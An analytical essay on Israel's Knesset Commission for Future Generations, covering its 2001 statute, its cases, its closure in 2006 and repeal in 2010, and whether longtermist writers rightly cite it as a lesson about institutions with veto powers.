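# Israel's Knesset Commission for Future Generations as a precedent in longtermist institutional design

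## What was Israel's Commission for Future Generations, and what powers did the law give it?

The Knesset Commission for Future Generations was a small office inside the Knesset, Israel's single-chamber parliament. Its head, the commissioner, was responsible for telling legislators how bills might affect people not yet born. The Knesset created the post in 2001, and the only person to hold it was Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge who had been legal adviser to one of the parliament's main committees. The office stopped working in 2006, and in 2010 the Knesset repealed the provisions that established it.

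The office was created to counter political short-termism, governments' tendency to give too little weight to effects beyond the next election or budget. Tyler John and William MacAskill argue in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021) that the stakes are enormous. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years left, and future people will probably outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. John and MacAskill give those people the same moral value as anyone alive now. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is of great moral importance because so many people may live in it.

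The word "longtermism" is newer than the Israeli office, whose founders mostly had the next generation or two in mind. Later writers nonetheless treat the commission as a test case. *Institutions for a Sustainable Future* (2021), a chapter from Cambridge University Press, reviews its five years as a national case study. *National Commission for Future Generations*, a profile on the NCSDs site about national sustainable development councils, repeats the World Future Council's claim that the office had an informal veto over lawmaking. Such claims need to be checked first against the statute.

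### Lapid's bill

The idea came from one politician, Joseph (Tommy) Lapid, a newcomer to parliament who led Shinui ("change"), a middle-class liberal party. No movement had campaigned for a commissioner and there had been no public debate about one, so the office began without public demand. Shoham and Lamay, in the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice* (2006), describe a wholly top-down process that began with Lapid's "personal revelation" about a blind spot in the way the Knesset made laws. They were writing from inside the commission, and they doubt, perhaps rightly, that an outside group could have got such a law passed.

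The explanatory notes to the bill, which the Knesset Commission for Future Generations later reprinted in its brochure, make two arguments. First, it is hard to work out what a law will do in a few years and harder still for a generation or two, and fast technological change adds to the difficulty. Second, politicians tend to deal with whatever troubles their voters now and hope that the rest will sort itself out, or at least become the problem of "another government or another Knesset". Lapid therefore wanted an ombudsman to speak for the unborn before the legislature. His examples were pollution of soil and air, harm to pension funds, genetic engineering and the side effects of new technology. He also cited the millennium bug, the flaw that left older computers unable to handle dates after 1999. He conceded that this had nothing to do with legislation, but thought that someone looking ahead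 would have prevented it.

The brochure gives October 2000 as the date Lapid presented the bill, but the copy in Shoham and Lamay's appendix is dated 10 January 2000. The dates refer to different versions. Lapid and five party colleagues tabled their private bill in January. A committee then had it rewritten, and the official gazette published the new version on 30 October, according to a footnote in the Knesset's official Hebrew text, *Knesset Law (Amendment No. 14)* (2001). The first reading followed on 21 November, and the law passed on 19 March 2001.

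The Knesset's *Minutes No. 159 of the Constitution, Law and Justice Committee* (2000) record some of the bargaining behind the rewrite, at a fifteen-minute meeting on 31 July. The government had decided to take no position on the bill, but the finance minister then appealed. A Justice Ministry lawyer explained that the minister had objected to creating a public corporation. Ministry lawyers had since worked out a new text with Lapid that put the office inside the Knesset. The Treasury's representative replied that the appeal still stood, since the money would now come from the Knesset's budget, which the government does not control. She put the cost at several million shekels a year. The chairman, Amnon Rubinstein, proposed writing down 2 to 10 million, but Lapid protested that this would scare off all the law's supporters, and Rubinstein settled on 1 to 2 million.

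The committee approved the bill for its first reading unanimously, but the minutes list only two members present, Rubinstein and Lapid. Shoham also attended, as the committee's legal adviser.

### What the 2001 law provided

The law placed the commissioner in the Knesset's committees because they do the detailed drafting of bills. A bill passes in three readings, which are votes of the plenum (all the members sitting together). A bill from an individual member first needs a preliminary vote in the plenum, after which a committee prepares it for the first reading. Once any bill has passed its first reading, a committee works through it before the second and third.

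Amendment No. 14 added sections 30 to 48 to the Knesset Law, the statute on the parliament's own workings. Under section 34 the procedure ran as follows:

1. The Knesset's secretariat sent the commissioner every bill that members or the government tabled. Committees sent him the regulations that came to them for approval or consultation, apart from legally confidential ones.
2. He picked out those with "particular relevance for future generations". For bills he notified the Speaker, who informed the committee chairs; for regulations he notified the committees directly.
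3. The chairs had to invite him to their debates on these items and agree the timing with him, leaving reasonable time to collect data and prepare an opinion.
4. A summary of his opinion on a bill then went to the plenum. If he gave it before the first reading, it appeared in the bill's explanatory notes; if later, in an appendix to the committee's proposal for the final readings.

He could also attend any other committee debate he liked, though secret ones only with the chair's permission.

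The third step is the closest thing in the law to a hard power. A committee that has to wait for an opinion cannot finish its bill, and Shoham and Lamay call this an implied authority to delay legislation, which the commissioner used rarely and behind the scenes. The English translation in the commission's brochure allows reasonable time "at his discretion" just after mentioning both the chairmen and the commissioner, so it is unclear whose discretion is meant. The Hebrew text gives the discretion to the committee's chair. A chair who thought two days enough could allow two days, and the law provided no appeal, so the power to delay depended on the cooperation of the people it was supposed to slow down.

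Section 35 gave the commissioner the stronger power to demand any information he needed for his work from bodies audited by the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor. These bodies included ministries, local authorities and state enterprises, and they had to comply. The responsible minister could block a disclosure that might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety, but had to release any harmless part. Other legal bans on disclosure also applied. Even so, Shoham and Lamay thought the power gave the commissioner an advantage over members of parliament, who often had no idea what state bodies were doing.

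The commissioner could write reports on his own initiative, and the relevant committee had to discuss them. He also had to submit an annual report to the Knesset, which the plenum had to debate. Knesset members could ask him for advice. Section 33 required him to follow only professional considerations.

A six-member public committee had to recommend at least two candidates for commissioner, each backed by four of its members. The committee consisted of the chairs of three Knesset committees and three academics chosen by the House Committee, which handles the parliament's internal affairs. The Speaker then appointed one of the candidates with the House Committee's approval. A candidate needed a degree and five years' experience in one of the commission's fields, and had to have stayed out of politics for two years. The term was five years, and the Speaker could reappoint the commissioner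 for further terms.

The Speaker and the House Committee could also remove the commissioner, but only for unfitting conduct, permanent incapacity or a serious criminal conviction, and only after a hearing. The commission had its own line in the Knesset's budget, and the House Committee set the rules for its staff.

These clauses protected the sitting commissioner better than the commission itself. Under Section 40, the Speaker was to appoint a successor between ninety and thirty days before a term ended, but only "if at all possible", and a deputy from the staff was to fill any gap. The law specified no consequence if nobody was appointed. It also did not entrench the commission, that is, make it harder to abolish than an institution created by an ordinary statute. None of the law's nineteen sections required a special majority for repeal.

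### What the redrafting removed and added

Lapid had asked for a rather different institution. The main changes between his bill and the law were these:

| | Lapid's bill (January 2000) | Law (March 2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Separate corporation with its own statute | Unit of the Knesset |
| Role | Representing future generations before Knesset and government | Advising the Knesset |
| Choice of commissioner | Secret vote of the Knesset | Speaker, from a public committee's shortlist |
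| Term | Seven years, once only | Five years, renewable |
| Subjects | Any issue the commissioner considered relevant | Twelve fields, plus any the Constitution Committee added |
| Regulations | Duty of ministers to consult the commissioner on regulations under laws he had marked as relevant | Opinions on regulations that came before a Knesset committee |
| Effects on future generations | A note in every bill at first reading | A summary of the commissioner's opinion, where he gave one |
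| Budget | Finance Committee, on the commissioner's proposal | Separate line in the Knesset's budget |

The biggest loss was a duty Lapid's proposal would have placed on ministers, who make many rules without a new act of parliament, to consult the commissioner before finalising any that affected the commissioner's concerns. Shoham and Lamay especially regretted this loss because pressures for short-sighted legislation often build up in ministries long before a bill exists. They thought no coalition would have accepted an institution with authority over both parliament and government. The finance minister's appeal is consistent with this view, although the minutes record an objection to the corporate form and the money, and nothing about the duty to consult.

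The note Lapid wanted in every bill was an early version of what is now called a posterity impact statement, a required published assessment of a proposed law's long-term effects. Under his plan, every bill would have included some account of its effects on future generations, whether or not the commissioner took an interest in it. The enacted law left that work to one small office, which had to choose which bills to examine. It also omitted Lapid's transitional provisions, which would have required the commissioner to review existing legislation within a year and allowed the Speaker to send bills back to committee if they had already left it when the commissioner took office.

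The record on independence is more mixed. The law let the Speaker alone decide whether a commissioner served a second term, which gave the commissioner a reason to please the Speaker that a single-term limit would have removed. Lapid's bill required a written request from twenty members and a special sitting of the plenum to remove a commissioner. The law required neither, but it limited the grounds for removal, which the bill had left open.

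Lapid's bill obliged committees to invite the commissioner but gave him no right to reasonable time. The redraft added that right, which let him delay legislation and was his strongest power in the legislative process. It also added the rule that put his opinion before the plenum. His access to information expanded from ministers to every body on the Comptroller's list, but with the security exception. Overall, the redraft reduced the commissioner's reach over the government and defined his role in committees more clearly.

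Defence and foreign affairs fell outside the commission's remit. Section 30 listed twelve fields: the environment, natural resources, building plans, health, education, demography, quality of life, law, the economy, technology, science and development. According to the July minutes, one member, Yael Dayan, had made a list a condition of her support, and Lapid agreed with her because a commissioner might otherwise stray into political matters. Shoham and Lamay call the list closed, which is slightly too strong, since the Constitution Committee could add any matter it thought important enough. In practice, defence and foreign affairs stayed excluded. Shoham, speaking in the Knesset's *Minutes No. 127 of the House Committee* (2010), treated foreign affairs and security as outside the law by definition. He and Lamay admitted that this could alienate people in a country whose politics revolve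 almost completely around defence, but they valued the neutrality it gave the commission.

Gaby Lasky and four other Knesset members proposed some of Lapid's lost provisions again in the *Commission for Future Generations Bill* (2021). It reuses much of his explanatory text and would again require a single seven-year term and a note in every bill. It does not revive the corporation or the ministers' duty to consult.

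Neither Lapid's bill nor the law gave the commissioner a formal veto. Once a committee had heard him, it could immediately vote against his advice, and Shoham and Lamay write that an unelected commissioner "cannot stop legislation". He also could not introduce bills. The Knesset Commission for Future Generations claims in its brochure that it received "the authority to initiate bills", but section 32, which lists the commissioner's functions, does not include that authority. The claim is true only in the loose sense that he could propose legislation and look for members willing to put their names to it.

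According to a note on the flow chart in the brochure, the commissioner did not have to submit an opinion if he had already agreed on changes to a bill while it was in committee.

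## What did the commission do, and why did it end?

Most of what is known about the commission's work comes from the people who did it. Shoham and Nira Lamay, a lawyer on his staff, wrote their chapter in the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice* about three years into the job. They are frank about the commission's difficulties but often leave out how a case ended. Shoham later supplied totals, which appear in the Knesset minutes of November 2010. Over five years the commission took up 273 issues, 93 of them bills, and produced 145 opinions and position papers and 73 recommendations on legislation. That is about 29 papers a year, a lot for so small an office, though the total doesn't show how many changed a law.

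### Finding a role

Shoham was appointed commissioner during a fight over the 2002 budget, when the public was protesting that parliament's own spending was rising while welfare was being cut. Reporters looking for a headline called the new office, with its abstract name, a luxury, and the members who had voted for it did not defend it. Two bills soon followed, one to reduce the commissioner's powers and one to abolish his post, but neither succeeded. Shoham and Lamay write that the public was more curious than hostile, and that the commissioner won members' attention by courting the media that had mocked him.

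He may not have won much of it. In June 2003 a subcommittee met to receive his report and discuss how the commission was organised. The Knesset's *Minutes No. 1 of the House Committee's Subcommittee on the Commissioner* (2003) list two members present, one of them the chairman, Omri Sharon.

The commission's work was limited from the start by a budget that paid for at most four professionals. In 2002 Naomi Hazan, an earlier chair of the subcommittee, told the commission that it would have to choose between responding to bills and working on wider policy, but it never quite did. Shoham and Lamay could not inspect every decision, so they came to think their time was best spent changing how decisions were made, for instance by altering who sat on a committee.

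The commission also had to decide whom it represented. Lapid's bill had defined future generations as people not yet born, but the law contained no definition. The commission settled on "the next baby to be born tomorrow morning", and in practice it counted children who were already alive. It did so when it backed a bill from Tamar Gozansky, who chaired the committee on children, requiring all proposed legislation to state its effect on children. The Knesset's *Minutes No. 138 of the Committee for the Advancement of the Status of the Child* (2002) record that Lamay was already attending for the commission in February 2002. The bill passed, and Shoham then oversaw the change it required in the Knesset's rules. The new requirement was close to the posterity impact statement Lapid had wanted, but it covered only children. This is one of the few cases with a clear result, although the bill was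 not the commission's own.

Choosing a standard took longer. David Passig, a futurologist, introduced the staff to backcasting, which means describing the future you want and then working backwards to the steps needed now. This gave them a method, but they still had to decide which future to aim for. They chose sustainable development, the idea that the present generation should meet its needs without preventing later generations from meeting theirs. It covered nearly all the fields in the statute, the United Nations had already endorsed it, and the word "development" reassured politicians who thought environmentalists opposed all building.

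Shoham and Lamay still had doubts about sustainable development. It offered little guidance on human reproductive cloning, which they thought could change the world future people live in. It was also so broad that almost any plan could claim to satisfy it, and they report that planners were unsure what it ruled out.

### The cases

The commissioner used his right to information against bodies reluctant to disclose it. He demanded pollution monitoring results from Israel's Water Commissioner and the internal records of the committee that approved genetic experiments on people. Shoham and Lamay cite both demands as examples of this power but do not describe what the documents contained or whether anything changed as a result.

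The Electrochemical Industries case had more effect. The government plant closed in 2004 and turned out to have contaminated its surroundings and its workers, most of whom, the two authors write, had related illnesses. Shoham asked for the workers' medical files, the names of the doctors who had treated them, the safety rules since the 1970s and the Environment Ministry's inspection reports. When the government did nothing, he took the story to the press. A public campaign followed and eventually, in their words, "legal attention to the matter". He was helping living workers here, and the case advanced through publicity, for which he needed no statutory power beyond access to the files.

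Shoham's work on the 2004 coastal law, which was meant to protect the shore for present and future generations, concentrated on the committee that would apply it. He argued that nearly every ministry except Environment would tend to relax limits on building, as would local authorities, which profit from the coast. He therefore pressed for a committee that balanced their representatives with planners, marine biologists, environmental groups and members of the public. The law passed, but Shoham and Lamay do not say whether the committee got this balance. Shoham made a similar argument about the committee that gives research grants to industry, where he wanted a seat for an academic expert on future technology.

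The commission's most ambitious project was a bill to make sustainable development a constitutional right. Its staff started work on the bill after returning from the 2002 Johannesburg summit. The commissioner could not introduce bills, so two Knesset members tabled it as a Basic Law, one of the statutes that serve Israel in place of a constitution. The coalition insisted on an ordinary law instead. The members tabled the bill again and were still looking for a text the government would accept when Shoham and Lamay wrote their account.

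Shoham later claimed two further successes. In 2006 he told members that the commission had made sure Israel Railways' property would go towards developing the railway, after a fight over 45 billion shekels. In 2010 he told members that it had started the Knesset's work on raising the retirement age. Both claims may well be true, but he was defending his office both times.

### A threat of delay before the budget

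The best example of the delaying power concerns a proposed law to integrate children with special needs into ordinary schools. The government wanted to postpone it for a few years to stay within its planned spending, but thousands of children would have missed the chance to be integrated. In committee, Shoham attacked the Finance Ministry's arithmetic. He said that the delay would save less than 1 percent of the budget and that society would pay far more later to support adults it had kept apart as children.

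He then told the officials that, if necessary, he would ask the chairman for reasonable time to prepare a fuller opinion. The vote on the 2003 budget was a few days away. The Knesset must dissolve and hold elections if it doesn't pass a budget by March of the year it covers, so a government trying to pass one has little time to spare. The government gave way and let the integration law pass.

Shoham and Lamay do not say which bill the commissioner would have held up. Delaying the integration law on its own would have suited the government. The threat makes sense if the law's postponement was part of the legislation that had to pass with the budget, because a committee waiting for his opinion could not then finish the package. The deadline was still some way off, so a few days' delay would not have brought the government down by itself. But it would have upset the timetable and given everyone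 else with a grievance time to reopen the deal, and the sum at stake was small enough that conceding was easier. This is a reconstruction, the only account of the episode comes from the commissioner's side, and the government may have had other reasons to back down.

The threat was dangerous to use because of the same deadline that made it effective. Opposition members were as unwilling as coalition members to lose their seats in an early election, so a commissioner who held up a budget would have had both sides against him. Shoham and Lamay give this as the reason he seldom used the power, and never by formal request. He probably also kept it informal because the chair might have responded to a formal request by granting only an extra afternoon.

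### How it ended

Shoham's five-year term ran out in November 2006. The new Speaker, Dalia Itzik, did not set up the public committee that had to propose candidates to succeed him.

On 30 October Avigdor Yitzhaki, who chaired the governing coalition, asked the House Committee to exempt a bill abolishing the post from the 45-day wait normally required before a private bill's first vote. According to the Knesset's *Minutes No. 45 of the House Committee* (2006), he wanted to act while the post was vacant because the law would protect a new commissioner for five years once appointed. He promised that a more efficient replacement would follow soon. Shelly Yachimovich, a Labour member, replied that she had looked hard for that good intention in his bill and had not found it.

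Yachimovich also said the Knesset was already breaking the law, because it should have appointed a successor by 28 October. Itzik disputed her dates, and the committee's chair, Ruhama Avraham, said the term ended in early November. The law required the Knesset to name a successor thirty days before the term ended. Even if the term ended on 28 November, the latest date anyone mentioned, that deadline had passed the day before the meeting. Avraham said she could not convene the selection committee without the Speaker, who thought the office needed reorganising first.

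Shoham, already on leave before retirement, came to argue for the institution. Before he spoke, Yaakov Margi, a member, asked that the commission's staff leave during the debate so that everyone could speak freely. Shoham said that if members thought he had done the job poorly, they could choose someone else and pay that person less. When he finished, the chair sent him and his staff out. Zehava Gal-On protested that the committee let lobbyists stay for discussions of their own interests.

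Nobody was appointed to the post, which stayed in the statute for four more years while the office disappeared. Some of the staff moved to other jobs in the Knesset and others were dismissed, according to Ackerman and Garma's *Commission for Future Generations*, a position paper from Reichman University. In 2010 Yariv Levin of Likud and Moshe Gafni of an ultra-Orthodox party proposed a one-line repeal. Gafni argued that the Knesset was disobeying its own law by leaving the post empty, and should therefore repeal the law. The House Committee approved the bill for its first reading by four votes to one on 23 November, and Ackerman and Garma date the final repeal to December. The Knesset's research centre took over the commission's research, but it could only supply information, not make recommendations.

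### Why members wanted it gone

Itzik's first complaint in 2006 was the commission's cost, which she called intolerable. She objected to the salaries, the offices and outside advisers' bills. Yitzhaki had found 5 million shekels for the commission in the next year's budget, while Shoham put its cost at 2.3 million for six posts, including his own. When a member asked why the figures differed, the chair referred the question to the Knesset's officials. Even the lower figure was above the 1 to 2 million that the founding committee had written down in 2000.

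But cost does not fully explain why the commission ended. Shoham had offered a cheaper commissioner, and Itzik answered that nothing justified the body's existence, since the legal department and the research centre could do its work. By 2010 the office was empty and cost nothing to run, yet members abolished it anyway. Refilling it would have cost money, and one member objected to paying for two bodies with overlapping jobs.

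Itzik also thought the commission was useless. She said she had never received a paper from it in her fourteen years as a member, though it had existed for only five of them. David Azoulay, who had chaired the committee that dealt with the environment, said he had hardly used the commission but used the research centre a great deal. Itzik reported that Avraham Poraz, who had signed Lapid's original bill, had told her "it was a failure". This is second-hand, and Itzik was arguing for abolition, but she named Poraz with his permission in front of colleagues who could have checked. Yachimovich agreed that the commission needed a fresh look, but she thought the problem was that it had no authority at all, so members were free to ignore it.

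Some Knesset members thought the commission had too much power. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes a 2013 paper by N. Teschner of the Knesset's research centre, which attributes the abolition to the commission's cost and to members' feeling that it had "too much authority to interfere in their work". The research centre had inherited part of the commission's job, so Teschner may not have been neutral, but the same complaint is easy to find in the minutes. The commission's own brochure, republished by the World Future Council (2016), is unlikely to have eased that concern, since it says the law was meant to give an office inside parliament "the means to prevent such legislation from taking place".

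Levin put this objection most carefully in the Knesset debate of 2010. He objected to an official declaring what future generations needed, though he did want long-term information, including forecasts. He gave the example of a forecast showing Bedouin settlements spreading across the Negev desert. One member would welcome that, another would see a danger to the state, and a third would look for a compromise. The forecast could not settle which of them was right, and Levin argued that voters elect members to have that argument. A commissioner also has opinions, he said, but speaks with a judge's prestige, so a politician who disagrees with him in public starts at a disadvantage, which Levin compared to debating the oracle at Delphi.

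Shoham answered that there was a lot of room between raw data and a political programme, and that somebody should be allowed to say "stop, there may be a question you have not asked". Nitzan Horowitz added that prime ministers keep a national security council although they already have a defence ministry, and nobody thinks its advice binds them. These are good replies to the charge of coercion, but they are weaker against Levin's point about prestige, which would apply even to an adviser with no formal powers. But Levin had entered parliament only in 2009 and had never worked with the commission, so his argument is better evidence for why the Knesset repealed the law than for why it left the post empty in 2006.

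Shoham told the same meeting that the move to close the commission began when the prime minister and the Speaker changed, and that it grew out of cases in which his support for long-term plans had hurt particular interests, which he did not name. In 2006 he had said that he often clashed with coalition chairmen, especially when he demanded a budget covering several years and more thought for the future in the Arrangements Law, the bundle of legislation that governments pass alongside the budget. Yitzhaki was a coalition chairman. This explanation fits the timing better than a general dislike of advice does, but it doesn't prove a motive.

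The commission had also lost its patron. Lapid's party, Shinui, won no seats in the March 2006 election, seven months before Yitzhaki's request. This may have made the office easier to close, though none of the participants gave it as a reason, and Poraz's reported verdict suggests that at least one founder would not have defended it. Itzik's arrival as Speaker probably mattered more, because the law let her end the commission's work simply by not starting the search for a successor.

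### Shoham's verdict, and attempts at revival

Shoham never accepted that the commission had failed. In 2006 he conceded to members that it had not always managed to persuade them, but insisted that it had prevented some serious mistakes and would have prevented others if they had listened. His book *Future Intelligence*, published shortly before the 2010 debate, gives a more general explanation. He told the committee that it contrasts a "space of survival", in which a government can barely see past tomorrow morning, with a space in which people deliberately create their future. He thought Israel was stuck in survival and its leaders had a blind spot that daily parliamentary work could not correct. In his view, they needed a body that would state a position without binding anyone. He said members had complained about the commission's delaying power, and he had no problem with cancelling that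 clause.

Neither the concession nor a compromise drafted by the national students' union and an umbrella group of environmental organisations saved the law. Levin thought the compromise, which added a public council, was much worse than the original.

Members have since introduced at least four bills to bring the office back in some form. Miki Haimovich proposed two, in successive Knessets, before Gaby Lasky and her colleagues introduced theirs in 2021. The Knesset text of Lasky's bill drops the right to reasonable time, so the commissioner could no longer have delayed a committee. It would also have let a majority of all Knesset members dismiss the commissioner, with no list of permitted grounds. But it would have restricted the job to people qualified to sit on the Supreme Court, the kind of commissioner Levin had feared.

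Naama Lazimi went further to meet his objection in her Knesset bill, the *Protection of the Rights of Future Generations Bill* (2023). The head of her proposed council would set out the range of a decision's consequences but could not take a position for or against it. Ackerman and Garma, by contrast, want to move the office out of the Knesset, place it under the prime minister and give it power to hold ministries to a work plan.

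## What lesson do longtermist writers draw from it, and does the record bear it out?

John and MacAskill discuss the commission in one sentence. They pair it with Hungary's commissioner for future generations, who served from 2008 to 2012, as evidence that institutions with a veto or similar power do not yet last. They conclude that reformers should create advisory bodies now and powerful ones later.

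### Advice first, power later

Their argument starts by sorting the causes of political short-termism into three kinds. Epistemic causes concern what politicians know. Distant effects are uncertain, so even a politician who cares about them has reason to give them less weight, and voters can see last year's economy but not the next decade's. Motivational causes concern what politicians want. They may be impatient or self-interested, and their friends and families are all alive now. Institutional causes, which hold back even politicians who know and care enough, include frequent elections, budgets that look only a few years ahead, donors who want quick results, and the lack of a reliable way to bind a later government to a promise.

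No single remedy would deal with all of these, so John and MacAskill propose three moderate reforms that they think governments could adopt at once. The first is a set of government research institutes that are free to choose their own subjects. Professional associations might select the researchers, and the legislature might have to read and answer their reports. The main precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote 750 studies for the US Congress between 1972 and 1995, when Congress closed it. In a 1990 survey, 91 percent of congressional staff rated its reports useful to very useful.

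The second reform is a futures assembly of 50 to 250 citizens, picked by lot, who would advise the national government on behalf of future generations. They would serve for about two years on roughly a legislator's salary. Unlike politicians, they would not need to win elections or please donors. No government has tried this, so the evidence comes from ordinary citizens' assemblies such as Ireland's, which prompted the referendum on the country's abortion ban.

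The third reform is the posterity impact statement, which Lapid had wanted in a simpler form. John and MacAskill would require one for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years, and would not let assessors ignore a harm merely because it was centuries away. The penalty for a bad result could be only embarrassment, or it could be financial, such as an insurance premium that legislators would pay against the expected damage.

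Their last proposal, which they call speculative, is an upper house devoted entirely to future generations. Every bill would have to pass both houses. A lottery would choose the upper house's members, some from among experts, and their pensions would depend on how their decisions had turned out decades later. The members sitting then might set those pensions, knowing that their own successors would judge them the same way.

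The paper brings up Israel as it turns from the moderate reforms to the upper house. The authors say that moderate reforms are feasible now and less likely to be repealed when the government changes. They cite Israel and Hungary as evidence that stronger institutions are "currently too partisan to survive an election cycle". The Israeli case thus serves as a reason to put off the upper house and lends some support to the idea that softer institutions are safer. The authors cite a single source for both countries.

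### The British study behind the claim

That source is Jones, O'Brien and Ryan's *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (2024), first published in 2018. They compared institutions in Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland, Singapore and Wales to see what Britain could learn, and judged them by their influence on decisions, their contribution to public debate and how long they lasted. Their table of powers lists "veto legislation" only for Israel. They write that the commissioner had "an effective veto power" over bills that went against the interests of future generations, but give no reference for this.

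Jones and colleagues concluded that politicians tend to reject a body that gets too much power too early, and that its powers should match the legitimacy that politicians and the public see in it. But politicians now seem unwilling to accept an institution strong enough to protect future generations, and one they would accept may be too weak to do much good. Jones and colleagues did not claim to have solved this problem. They chose the feasible option because a small step seemed better than none, and accepted that it might not be nearly enough.

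The British constitution gave them another reason to take this approach. Parliament can repeal any statute, so a British commissioner could not rely on legal entrenchment and would need support in every party. Their first recommendation was therefore an all-party parliamentary group, an informal body in which members of different parties meet over a shared interest. Setting one up takes about ten willing parliamentarians and no legislation. They hoped the group would build enough support for a later joint committee of both Houses, which would check every government bill for its effects on future generations. The authors were involved in creating the group, which registered in October 2017. The Israeli case thus had a small practical effect in Westminster, as part of the argument for starting with a body that could not delay legislation.

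The Israeli precedent also counted against the philosopher Rupert Read's proposal for a panel of guardians, chosen by lot like a jury, who could veto laws that threatened the basic needs of future people. Jones and colleagues rejected the idea partly because "institutions with veto powers did not last long". But Israel's commission is the only institution their table lists as having a veto, so the generalisation rests on one case, and it is doubtful whether the commission really had that power.

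They were more careful when they discussed the closure itself, writing that the veto "may be one of the reasons" for it and also reporting budgetary ones. In their conclusions they drop this qualification and use Israel and Hungary to illustrate the danger of too much power too soon. They also write that the commission had only a five-year mandate, but five years was the commissioner's term, and the commission had no end date. The mistake matters because an office with a fixed mandate can end without anyone deciding to abolish it.

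### Was there a veto?

The law gave the commissioner no formal veto. The word "veto" probably entered the literature through a brochure from the World Future Council, a Hamburg foundation that campaigns for such offices. *Guarding our Future* (Göpel and Pearce, 2013) claimed that the commission "effectively had informal veto power" and compared this to a filibuster in the US Congress, citing a 2006 chapter by Shoham and Lamay. Jones and colleagues cite the same brochure, but only for the budgetary reasons behind the commission's closure. If they also took the veto claim from it, they dropped the word "informal".

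The phrase "effective veto" is still defensible. Suppose a government has to pass a bill by a fixed date, and waiting for the commissioner's opinion would make it miss that date. His request for time would then defeat the bill, just as a veto would, so the government should be willing to concede anything worth less to it than the bill. Even a small risk of defeat can give him leverage. If the delay has a one in ten chance of defeating the bill, the government should still be willing to concede anything worth less to it than a tenth of the bill.

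Officials who expect trouble will settle early, which seems to be how Shoham's threat before the 2003 budget worked. The lack of formal delays therefore proves little, since such settlements leave nothing in the minutes.

But most bills have no such deadline, so a majority can usually wait and still pass its bill. The committee's chair also decided how much time was reasonable, so the commissioner could not prolong the delay to put pressure on the majority. The comparison with the filibuster therefore overstates his power. A filibuster on an ordinary bill in the US Senate can last until sixty of the hundred senators vote to end it, whereas the commissioner could not raise the number of votes a bill needed.

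The commissioner had a weak suspensive veto, which is a power to delay a measure temporarily. Even that is unusual. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, note that the Welsh commissioner has no suspensive veto, although they cite a review that found no other office of this kind now operating with hard powers. Jones and colleagues were therefore right that the Israeli office had a power most others lack, but calling it an "effective veto" is misleading except in the last days before a budget.

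### What is left of the lesson

If the commission was an advisory body with a limited delaying power, its abolition is not evidence that parliaments abolish institutions with vetoes. The only evidence for that claim would then be Hungary, whose commissioner could take cases to court.

A defender of John and MacAskill could reply that this strengthens the argument. If the Knesset could not tolerate a commissioner who asked for time, it would hardly have tolerated one who could block a bill. The reply is good to the extent that members closed the office because it interfered with them, and some did resent the interference. But Itzik thought the commission was useless, and Yachimovich thought it had no power. Legislators can also close an office because too few people would miss it, and in that case more power might have helped.

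Shoham's 2010 offer to give up the delaying power, the one rough test in the record, did not save the law. The offer came very late, but it would probably have changed some votes if the delaying power had been the main objection.

The commission already looked a lot like the moderate reforms, which is a further problem for the advice to start softly. Committees had to discuss its reports, much as John and MacAskill would have a legislature respond to a research institute. Summaries of its opinions accompanied the bills it selected, as a kind of posterity impact statement. So the case is at least as much a warning about advisory bodies as about powerful ones. To illustrate the dilemma in Jones and colleagues, an institution must have been short-lived because it was strong, so the commission, which was short-lived but fairly weak, is a poor example.

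Perhaps members disliked advocacy. The Knesset got rid of an official who took positions and kept a research centre that only supplied information. If so, the Israeli case gives some support to research institutes but counts against futures assemblies. John and MacAskill expect an assembly's recommendations to carry nearly the authority of a public consensus, so that ignoring them would damage a government's reputation. Levin objected to the commissioner having this kind of prestige. An assembly drawn by lot would at least have a better claim than a retired judge to speak for the public, though perhaps not for the unborn.

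The phrase about surviving "an election cycle" is wrong for Israel if taken literally. Israelis elected a new Knesset on 28 January 2003, less than two years after the law passed, and the commission kept working until after the next election, in 2006.

The phrase fits the record better when read more loosely. The 2003 election kept Ariel Sharon in office as prime minister and raised Shinui from six seats to fifteen, which brought Lapid, the commission's patron, into the cabinet. The 2006 election left Lapid out of parliament, and nobody replaced Shoham. This suggests that the commission depended on having friends in power.

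"Partisan" still seems the wrong word, because the commission's critics and defenders did not divide neatly by party. Yachimovich spoke against the closure although her party was in the governing coalition, and Poraz, one of the original sponsors, reportedly called the office a failure.

### Would the moderate reforms work?

The Israeli precedent offers the moderate reforms less support, so they have to be judged on their own merits. The physicist Jess Riedel questioned those merits in July 2020, after reading the paper before its publication. Riedel's objections come from public choice, the branch of economics that assumes politicians and officials follow their own interests much as everyone else does. Riedel asked what would stop groups with short-term interests from capturing the research institutes, and why members of a futures assembly would work for future people merely because their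 mandate required it. Riedel also asked whether opponents of a project would use posterity impact statements to delay it for reasons of their own, as they often have with environmental impact statements.

John answered that professional associations or a lottery could choose the researchers, and that frequent changes of staff would make capture harder. John conceded that the assembly's design had no strong mechanism for making members care more about the future. It relied on the concern most people already have and removed some obstacles to acting on it, such as elections and party pressure. John later proposed an assembly with explicit incentives to serve future generations, in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*.

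John found the objection to impact statements the hardest to answer. Forecasts about the far future are harder to check than environmental ones, and John agreed that people have used environmental impact statements to block projects on spurious grounds. A non-partisan research institute could write the statements instead of politicians, but John was unsure this would be enough.

The Israeli record partly supports Riedel's worry. Shoham's threat before the 2003 budget served a good cause, but he used a power meant to protect future generations to win a dispute between people alive today. A commissioner with other sympathies could have done the same for a worse cause.

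### Other uses of the case

Göpel and Pearce also believed the commission had a veto, but counted it in the commission's favour. They wanted governments to appoint a "guardian" for future generations and admired the Israeli office for covering twelve policy areas when similar offices elsewhere dealt mostly with the environment. They criticised it because citizens could not petition it, it had been created from the top down, and legislators and the media tended to influence its opinions. They attributed its closure to the budget. They thought such an office needed more independence and public support, and saw no need to reduce its power.

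John was worried about whether such institutions would survive before the paper with MacAskill. *Institutions for Future Generations* (John 2019) lists 33 possible designs, from impact assessments to a fourth branch of government. No entry mentions Israel, but in the discussion below the list John remarked that many recent institutions of this kind had not survived "even one election cycle". John had already read the study by Jones and colleagues when a reader pointed to it.

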